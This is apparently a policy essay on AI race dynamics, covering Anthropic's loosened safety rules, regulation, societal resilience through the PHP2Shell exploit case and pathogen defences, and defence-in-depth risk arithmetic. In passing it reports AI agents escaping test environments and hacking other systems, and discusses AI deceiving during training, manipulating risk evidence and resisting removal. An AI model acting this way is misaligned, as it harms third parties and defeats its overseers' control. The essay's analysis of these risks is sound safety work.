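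Anthropic had already narrowed its rules at a convenient time. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it decided that the standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger from models at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That reasoning may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

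Version 3.0 did add some duties. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets and not hard commitments. A company can publish both without falling far behind in a race. They help outsiders notice when it lowers its standards but do not stop it from doing so.

### Two firms

Whether one firm's restraint helps depends on whether its model would replace its rival's model or add to the danger from the rival's model. Suppose a careful firm's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with full safeguards and a 5% chance with partial ones, while a hasty firm's model has a 10% chance. Full safeguards take so long that the hasty firm would gain the lead.

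If only the leading model can cause a catastrophe, the careful firm doubles the risk from 5% to 10% by insisting on full safeguards. This is the best argument for conditional promises. But if either model can cause one independently, full safeguards at the careful firm lower the total risk from 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) with partial safeguards to 11.8% (1 − 0.98 × 0.9), even though the hasty firm carries on.

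A competitor clause is easier to defend for safeguards against misuse than for precautions against losing control. One firm's safeguards against misuse may achieve little, because a terrorist who can't get help from a well-guarded model can turn to a badly guarded one. The risk of losing control more nearly adds up across companies, since each company's system can escape on its own.

Conditional promises can also lead competing developers to weaken their safeguards in turn. Suppose two firms both start with safeguards worth 100 points. Each may relax its safeguards if the other's are weaker, as long as it stays 5 points above its estimate of the other's. Neither can verify the other's safeguards, and each suspects they are only 80% as good as claimed. The first firm estimates the second's safeguards at 80 points and lowers its own to 85. The second then estimates the first's at 68 and lowers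 its own to 73. The first goes down to about 63 and the second to about 56, and if they continue, both approach 25. Both firms have kept their promises throughout. If an auditor they both trusted had confirmed the original 100 points, neither would have had grounds to lower its safeguards.

Competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy responsible practices because these attract talented staff. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few of these messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks to 11 other companies fits his account. However, a framework is easy to publish, and the incentive to copy a long delay is likely to be much weaker.

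### The November statement and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

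According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the centre also alleged that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to investors as a core advantage. It criticised the company for weakening its policy in February and accused it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

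They include safety researchers, but also accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The length and variety of the list are good evidence that many people distrust the company, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy.

Nate Soares, one of the signatories, noted in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that the leaders of AI companies excuse their work by saying they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He was unsure whether that excuse was good enough, but argued that anyone who relies on it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

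In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants laws to require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators inside companies, and to limit AI self-improvement and the overall pace of the most advanced work.

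Anthropic's CEO also disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently did not punish the delay, though share prices move for many reasons.

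The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down without a binding promise. But the company chose when to delay and for how long, and nobody could have held it to a longer delay.

Another of Amodei's proposals roughly shows how much restraint Anthropic will accept alone. He suggests that after training a significantly more powerful model, developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. One would expect this difference from a company that believes in the precaution but fears falling behind its competitors.

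### What outside checks found

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed internal data from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

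METR also reviewed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and found that it understated the acceleration. The report includes an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of the report's reasoning. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss, but its assessment is no substitute for METR's, because Anthropic warns in its own policy that AI might manipulate the evidence once it does much of the work behind a risk assessment.

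Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. States face the same dilemma when they decide what to show arms inspectors.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's policy allows this because either an expected or an observed doubling of progress meets the threshold. METR's estimate also suggests that the threshold has been met but does not establish it, because the estimate covers well-specified tasks and the threshold concerns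 AI capabilities as a whole.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to work on ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models more thoroughly for hidden goals. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, with security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels and controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic would have to delay to meet such a standard if it were clearly ahead, but Amodei has remarked that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic would not consider itself far enough ahead.

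The announcement was a warning to people worried about safety, but prospective investors could read it as a sign that Anthropic was pulling away from its competitors.

### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Safety frameworks were developed mainly around the decision to release a model, but these agents did damage during testing. A company that applies its strongest safeguards only at release will be too late to prevent such an accident. These cases also weaken the idea that a developer can safely race ahead in private as long as it is careful about what it releases.

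The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 2026). By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI law exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing. If they are right, European regulators have the least power over the testing stage, when the agents escaped.

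### A common floor

If every competitor had to meet the same minimum standard, none could use another's carelessness to excuse its own. The standards tried so far differ mainly in whether anyone can enforce them.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

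The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that kept to the Call could still fall behind Google.

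Courts might penalize AI companies where agreements do not. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe new lawsuits against these companies over loss of control. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the threat of one does little to prevent a catastrophe that the company might not survive.

Some governments have turned the frameworks into law. GovAI credits the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. This gives a company more reason to keep its promises but still leaves it free to promise less, as Anthropic did in February.

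Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares in November, so a developer of its size could pay such a fine and keep operating. Losing European customers to a rival that followed the rules would be a stronger deterrent.

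By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which fits Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

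The proposals differ in how much they would demand of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but agents can escape before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would address this by placing government evaluators inside companies and making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

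Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If AI progress has doubled in speed, developers would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years.

A binding American or European standard would ease the fear of losing to another Western company, but not Amodei's fear of authoritarian states. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured between the best Chinese open-weight model and the closed models it had matched. Chinese developers might also slow down, since they learn partly from American models, but a law binding only American companies could not force them to.

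## Making society harder to damage

Even if a law slows American companies, criminals can still get a dangerous capability from a model published elsewhere. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, and examines how people can reduce the harm. It calls this adaptation, as in climate policy, where flood defences limit the damage from warming that emissions cuts don't prevent.

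Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of cars. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970, then fell even though that number kept growing. Manufacturers added seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags without making cars slower, while governments enforced speed limits and ran safety campaigns. But this took decades, and AI developers release better models every few months.

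### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events in which someone uses AI dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. People can try to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the wider damage.

One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details. It can defend itself by training them to spot fake emails and by requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in and sells its designs to a foreign government, false documents that the company planted among the real ones can limit the damage. These measures work whichever AI model the criminal used, so they still help when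 restrictions on models have failed.

To become harder to damage, a society has to assess the risks from new AI systems, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and check whether they work. It uses what it learns in the next assessment. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

Early information gives people more time to respond. Developers can report large training runs before a model exists, test the model before release, and later publish figures on how customers use it. The US government research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Carrying out a response can be harder than deciding on one. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create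 problems faster than institutions can solve them.

The framework helps people think of measures, but to judge which are worth the money, they have to look at particular threats.

### A power grid and a pathogen

The same three kinds of measure apply to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid and to one that uses it to make a pathogen:

| | Attack on a power grid | Release of a pathogen |
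|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | Police forces cooperate to find and prosecute the attackers | DNA suppliers screen orders, and laboratories track dangerous materials |
| **Defend** | Operators fix software flaws quickly and warn each other of attacks | People wear protective masks, and buildings filter their air |
| **Remedy** | Hospitals have backup power, and operators practise restarting the grid | Health services detect the outbreak, isolate cases, and provide treatment and vaccines |

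Hackers have already cut the power to Ukrainian cities in state-level attacks, without help from AI. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could give the same ability to small groups, which fear retaliation less and so may be more willing to attack.

Backup systems matter because modern services depend on each other in ways few people notice. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, reports that in October 2026 a power problem in one London zone of Google's cloud service disrupted the banks Lloyds, HSBC and Revolut, as well as Royal Mail. This was not an attack, but a bank that can move its work to a second site is safer from both accidents and attackers.

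Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a group trying to make a pathogen needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps.

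If nine in ten companies screen their orders, an attacker who knows this will go to one that doesn't. Screening for known pathogens may also miss a new design. So a country has to prepare for an outbreak as well as try to prevent one.

Disease surveillance, such as testing sewage and patients for unusual infections, helps officials discover outbreaks earlier. If cases double every three days, an outbreak they discover on day 30 has 16 times as many cases as one they discover on day 18. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air then slow the spread. If each infected person would normally infect three others, masks that halve this number reduce it to 1.5, and the outbreak still grows. Cleaner air that prevents 40% of the remaining infections reduces it to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks, which neither measure would have achieved alone.

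Masks and air filters work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen before, so a government can stockpile them before it knows what an attacker will use. Developers usually need to identify the pathogen before they can make a vaccine.

### The adaptation buffer

The best AI models gain new abilities some time before cheap, widely available models do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer because people can use it to prepare. She considers making the most of these buffers "a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy" than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

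How well a buffer protects people depends on how long their defences take to build. If an ability spreads in six months and the defence takes nine, people have no defence for three months. In general:

months without a defence = month defences are ready − month attackers gain the ability

A negative answer means that the defenders finish early. Some variations on this example show how much depends on who gets the model first:

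| What happens | Attackers gain the ability | Defences are ready | Months without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model to everyone, and attackers get past its safeguards | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 |
| The developer keeps the model private, and defenders start work without it | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 |
| Defenders get a warning three months before the model is ready | Month 6 | Month 6 | 0 |
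| Defenders get the private model, which cuts their work to five months | Month 6 | Month 5 | 0 |
| Defenders get the private model, but a thief steals it after two months | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 |

Early access to a model lets defenders start before attackers do and gives them a better tool for the work. Theft of the model's weights can cancel most of this benefit, so a developer that relies on a buffer also has to guard the weights.

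Defences are rarely ready everywhere on the same day. If a million computers are vulnerable and owners update a quarter of the remainder each month, about 178,000 are still vulnerable after six months. If owners update half of the remainder each month, only about 16,000 are. Helping slow organisations to install a fix may therefore do more good than finding the fix a few weeks sooner.

Defenders also have to prepare for the next ability. If a new one appears every four months and each defence takes the same team nine months, the team falls another five months behind each time. It can keep up only if it grows, works faster, or builds defences that protect against many threats at once.

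### How Anthropic released Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This created a buffer of about five months. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool, which was a gain for security. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it, so the number of discoveries overstates how much safer people became. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended. These organisations may not have anyone who can act on a list of flaws.

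### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, tested what defenders can do with a head start. Security researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the code because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to build an attack, called PHP2Shell, that could seize control of a computer running PHP (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

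Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and a small group kept the secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a repair. Pearlman recounts that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Preparing this fix for one piece of software took almost half as long as it took an open-weight model to approach Mythos.

The group planned to publish the fix on Thursday 22 October, but details leaked onto internet forums two days earlier, and Calif itself published a video of the attack by mistake. Another security firm, watchTowr, then confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought its release forward by a day. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that website owners needed.

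People shared a change of settings that was supposed to block the attack. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) includes a reply from a PHP developer, who said that the only remedy was to upgrade. Secrecy gave the developers time to repair the software but kept everyone else from preparing, so website owners had to act on rumours until the fix came out.

Many organisations took their services offline. Dowling reports that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks did the same. Going offline for a few hours is a defence that does little harm to a website, but at a bank it does some of the damage that an attacker would have done.

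Some attackers started before the leak. Amazon found that one had tried the technique on 17 October, four days before the fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large numbers of attempts began soon after the release, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Fixes commonly prompt attacks like these, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness.

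By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that four days later a researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers. He had made those servers easy to attack, so the break-ins showed that the technique worked but not that it worked everywhere. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said that his company had a private version of the attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers.

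On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws, although researchers had still seen no mass attacks, according to Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that suspected Chinese hackers used AI to help take full control of 25 servers and reached a network linked to the US government. Corvin, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026), reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

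On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a further flaw that reopened the route after the first fix. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the emergency had been real or the industry had overreacted. The successful break-ins show that it was real. Why the damage was so limited is less clear. The defenders' head start helped, but Germany's cybersecurity agency also found the attack more complicated than expected, and a simpler one might have done far more harm in the four days before the fix.

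### Whether attackers outpace defenders

Defenders must fix every flaw to rule out a successful attack, but they can gain a lot by fixing most of them, because an attacker still has to find one that remains. If a system has 100 serious flaws and defenders fix 95 of them, an attacker with a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw has about a 41% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^5). If defenders fix 99, the chance falls to 10%.

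Defenders gain more if they use the same AI as the attackers, because it will tend to find the same flaws. Attackers then mostly discover weaknesses that the defenders have already fixed. This is the best technical argument for giving defenders early access. The argument fails if the attacker has a better model or if the system's owner never installs the fixes.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from the history of fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have been finding flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but they became mainly a tool for defence because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that there have been bad periods, such as the early internet, when teenagers brought down major websites.

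The PHP case partly supports them, since defenders used AI to discover the attack and had a fix within months. But it weakens the comparison with older tools. The bugs had been in PHP for more than a decade, and people who examined them in 2024 thought nobody could exploit them, but AI turned them into an attack. Many organisations have similar lists of minor bugs they chose not to fix, and may have to look at them again.

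Success in protecting software is also weak evidence that society can protect itself from biological threats. A programmer can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before the public can receive it, and the pathogen spreads by itself in the meantime. A six-month buffer may be long enough to repair important software but far too short to protect a population from a new disease. Stockpiles and clean air help because governments can prepare them before the buffer begins, but somebody has to pay for them in years without an outbreak.

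### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should rely on resilience instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They object that a defence that depends on keeping a model secret fails everywhere after one theft or the discovery of one cheaper training method. Restriction can also leave many companies dependent on the same few models, so a single weakness affects them all.

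Opponents of restricting AI also object to the political consequences. Nuclear non-proliferation needed decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military force, although uranium is easier to control than AI. A government serious about restricting AI would therefore have to keep extending its powers, perhaps to control research papers and the movement of scientists. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later dropped most of these limits, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

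Their explanation of why governments neglect resilience is persuasive. An official can restrict a company with one order, while protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Restriction also puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find satisfying.

The case against restriction is weaker if the restriction is only meant to gain time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare, and that limiting access might help in the short run. Without any restriction, the buffer in the earlier example would disappear. The two approaches therefore depend on each other, because defenders need time to build defences before hospitals can install them, and a delay achieves little unless people use it.

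### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson argues that resilience can help a state or company win a race, whereas most tools for managing one require it to give something up. The country that first develops very advanced AI will receive the benefits over many years and suffer losses from accidents and misuse along the way, so the winner will be the country with the most left after those losses. He finds that neither the American nor the Chinese AI strategy treats managing risk as a source of national advantage.

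He extends his comparison between AI accidents and fires to four possible futures. In the best, small fires do little harm compared with AI's benefits. In the second, fires are larger or more frequent, and the benefits only slightly outweigh the harm. In the third, wildfires spread between companies and countries, and the harm slightly outweighs the benefits. In the worst, a firestorm does harm that far outweighs the benefits.

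Jackson illustrates the two middle futures with a runner-up that gets the technology late but has 5% lower costs than the winner. Some invented numbers extend this to all four. AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner has a three-year head start:

| Future | Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly result | Runner-up's yearly result | When the runner-up's total overtakes the winner's |
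|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small fires** | 20 | +80 | +81 | 240 years after it starts |
| **Larger fires** | 96 | +4 | +8.8 | 2.5 years after it starts |
| **Wildfires** | 104 | −4 | +1.2 | As soon as it starts |
| **Firestorm** | 200 | −100 | −90 | As soon as it starts, but both face ruin |

A small advantage in resilience thus decides the contest only when AI's costs are close to its benefits. When the fires are small, the head start matters far more. Jackson's argument should appeal most to leaders who already expect a lot of damage, and may not persuade those who think the danger is exaggerated.

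His practical advice is useful in any of these futures. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't produce thousands of them. People who let an agent manage their money can keep a separate account that it can't access. Operators of power and water systems can keep a way to run them by hand, even though this is less efficient. They can also work out quickly what caused a failure, so they know what to repair.

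However, Jackson himself gives a reason companies may invest too little. If a careless supplier's AI accidents can spread to everyone connected to it, a careful company still suffers and may decide its own precautions are not worth paying for. Researchers studying protection against terrorism after 2001 found the same problem. Businesses can agree on common standards, or a government can set them, but then the advantage no longer comes from each company acting alone.

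States can build resilience without trusting each other. Backup generators protect a hospital whether or not a rival keeps its promises, and they do not threaten anyone. But if a state prepares so thoroughly that it no longer fears retaliation, its rival might suspect that it is getting ready to attack.

### Countries that cannot afford the defences

When a developer publishes a model, people in every country can download it the same day. Defences spread much more slowly, because they depend on engineers, clinics, supply chains and officials the public trusts. If a dangerous ability spreads in six months, a rich country that needs nine months to prepare is undefended for three months, and a poor country that needs two years is undefended for 18.

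Some defences are easy to share. The PHP fix cost nothing to download, and a country can copy a good screening rule for DNA orders without repeating the research behind it. But someone still has to install the software or enforce the rule. A country with few electrical engineers may also take much longer to restore power after an attack on its grid.

A developer cannot judge a release safe merely because its own country is well prepared. Developers and rich governments could pay for defences in the places where a model will be used, and consider the least protected of those places when deciding how long to delay a release. Rich countries would benefit too, because diseases cross borders and hackers can use poorly defended computers to attack others. They may still prefer to spend the money at home. Help that leaves a country dependent on a foreign company's software also creates a new weakness.

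### Preparing for damage and taking more risks

Good defences may make developers and governments more willing to take risks. If accidents do less harm, a politician can more easily argue that AI needs no regulation. But ordinary accidents would have to become much more common to cancel the benefit of better defences. If preparation reduces the damage from each accident by 40%, developers would have to cause about two-thirds more accidents to bring total damage back to its earlier level.

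This reassurance does not apply to a catastrophe that preparation cannot make less severe. If resilience leads developers to accept a 10% higher risk of losing control of their systems, a hospital's backup generator does nothing to offset that increase. A country could therefore reduce the harm from everyday AI accidents while making the worst one more likely. Governments can reduce this problem by not treating resilience as a reason to relax the rules on the most dangerous research.

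### When there may be no recovery

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies leave a growing share of important decisions to AI because it seems to do the work better. Governments could avoid this by limiting automation in critical roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. They could defend against it by requiring human review and protecting whistleblowers. They could remedy it by removing harmful AI systems from positions of power, assuming people are still able to do so.

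There would be no remedy if a system could resist removal. Giving defenders early access to a model would not help much either, because an accident might happen inside the laboratory before defenders or customers had seen the model. Lawfare criticizes licensing rules that focus on releases for a similar reason, since some of the most serious risks may come from what companies do with their models internally.

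Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of catastrophe is speculative, meaning nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. They expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work, where a system that misunderstood its instructions would soon fail. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and think researchers can learn to detect it.

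Their reply is reasonable when a hospital or bank is adopting a new product. It does not cover the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got out of their test environments, because those agents did damage before anybody had decided to trust them. The two also acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as publishing powerful models so that more people can use them for defence, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would cautiously go ahead for now and be ready to change course. That plan is risky for published weights because nobody can recall them.

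Other forms of resilience make it easier to keep control of AI. If a country can run its power grid, banks and hospitals without AI, officials can switch off a system that behaves strangely even if they are not yet sure that anything is wrong. Without such fallbacks, they would hesitate because the shutdown itself would be a disaster. Manual controls make people more likely to act on an early warning while they still can, although they cannot defeat a hostile superintelligence.

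## How much risk remains when the measures are combined

Export controls, inspections, incident channels and backup generators can all fail. A government that combines them hopes that when one fails, another will still work. Engineers call this defence in depth. How much protection it gives depends on whether the measures fail for different reasons.

### Layers that fail together

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, in the paper's narrower sense, lets enough people survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover. For an engineered virus, screening DNA orders is prevention, masks and quarantine are response, and isolated communities provide resilience.

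A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any of the three halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to target the probability they can halve the most times with their budget. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor target. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, little can keep the damage local, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. A large budget should usually go towards reducing all three probabilities, because the cheap ways to reduce any one of them run out.

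If each layer fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of some event that defeats all three at once. The total becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. Some variations show what would bring it down:

| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10% |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate | 1.01% |
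| Add a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time | 1.01% |
| Halve the chance of the shared cause | 0.60% |

The product formula still works in this example, but g and e are no longer 10%. When prevention has failed, response fails about 18% of the time. When both have failed, resilience fails about 55% of the time, because two failures in a row make it more likely that the shared cause is present. Testing each layer separately would not reveal these higher failure rates.

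In a technology race, a single cause could plausibly make several measures fail together. A developer in a hurry may test less, guard its model weights less carefully and give defenders less time to prepare. A breakdown in relations, such as a serious quarrel over Taiwan, could end inspections, leave calls on the incident channel unanswered and make sabotage more likely, all in the same week. Reliance on one AI system is a third possible cause. If a company uses the same model to write its code, check that code and watch its other agents, and power companies use that model to defend the grid, a single hidden flaw could defeat every layer.

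Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken many defences "risk factors", and suggest that reducing them may do more good than preparing for particular dangers. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the crowding removed a safeguard by preventing planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Their formula leaves out such interactions between layers and between risks.

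Ten methods that each failed 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but they would be no better than a single method if they always failed together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses in seven technical methods for making AI safe by comparing them against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as an AI system pretending during training to share its makers' goals.

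Three cheap methods, which train a model on feedback from people or other models, shared five of the seven weaknesses. Two expensive methods avoided most of the seven, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for them and risk falling behind. They see more hope in combining two moderately priced methods. In one, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and in the other, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. These two methods clearly share only one of the seven weaknesses, which is that both fail if a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai knew of no developer that had used debate to train a leading model. But it gives a specific reason to expect that racing companies will choose safety measures that fail together.

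Adding layers can also change how people behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards at a nuclear site may make it less secure, because they may share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or encourage managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that managers should think carefully about numbers, since more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same applies to AI safeguards, where a second monitor is worth having if it would detect what the first one misses.

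### How small risks add up

Even good layers leave some risk, and people face it again every year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − r)^n

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 200 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 10% | 39% | 87% | Almost certain |
| 0.1%, constant | 1% | 5% | 18% | Almost certain |
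| 1% at first, halving every decade | 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Making a constant yearly risk ten times smaller makes the time before a catastrophe about ten times longer, but catastrophe still becomes almost certain eventually. In the last row, the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years. The later decades add so little that the total never goes much above 18%. Management can therefore be enough on its own only if the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero. If it stopped falling at 0.1%, the total would keep climbing towards 100%.

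More than half of the 18% comes from the first decade. If the risk stayed at 1% for twenty years before it began to halve, the total would be about 26%, and if it halved every five years from the start, the total would be under 10%. Early improvements therefore reduce the total much more than late ones. But AI may raise the yearly risk at first, because the systems grow more capable and more people obtain them. Safeguards that never improve would then give less protection each year.

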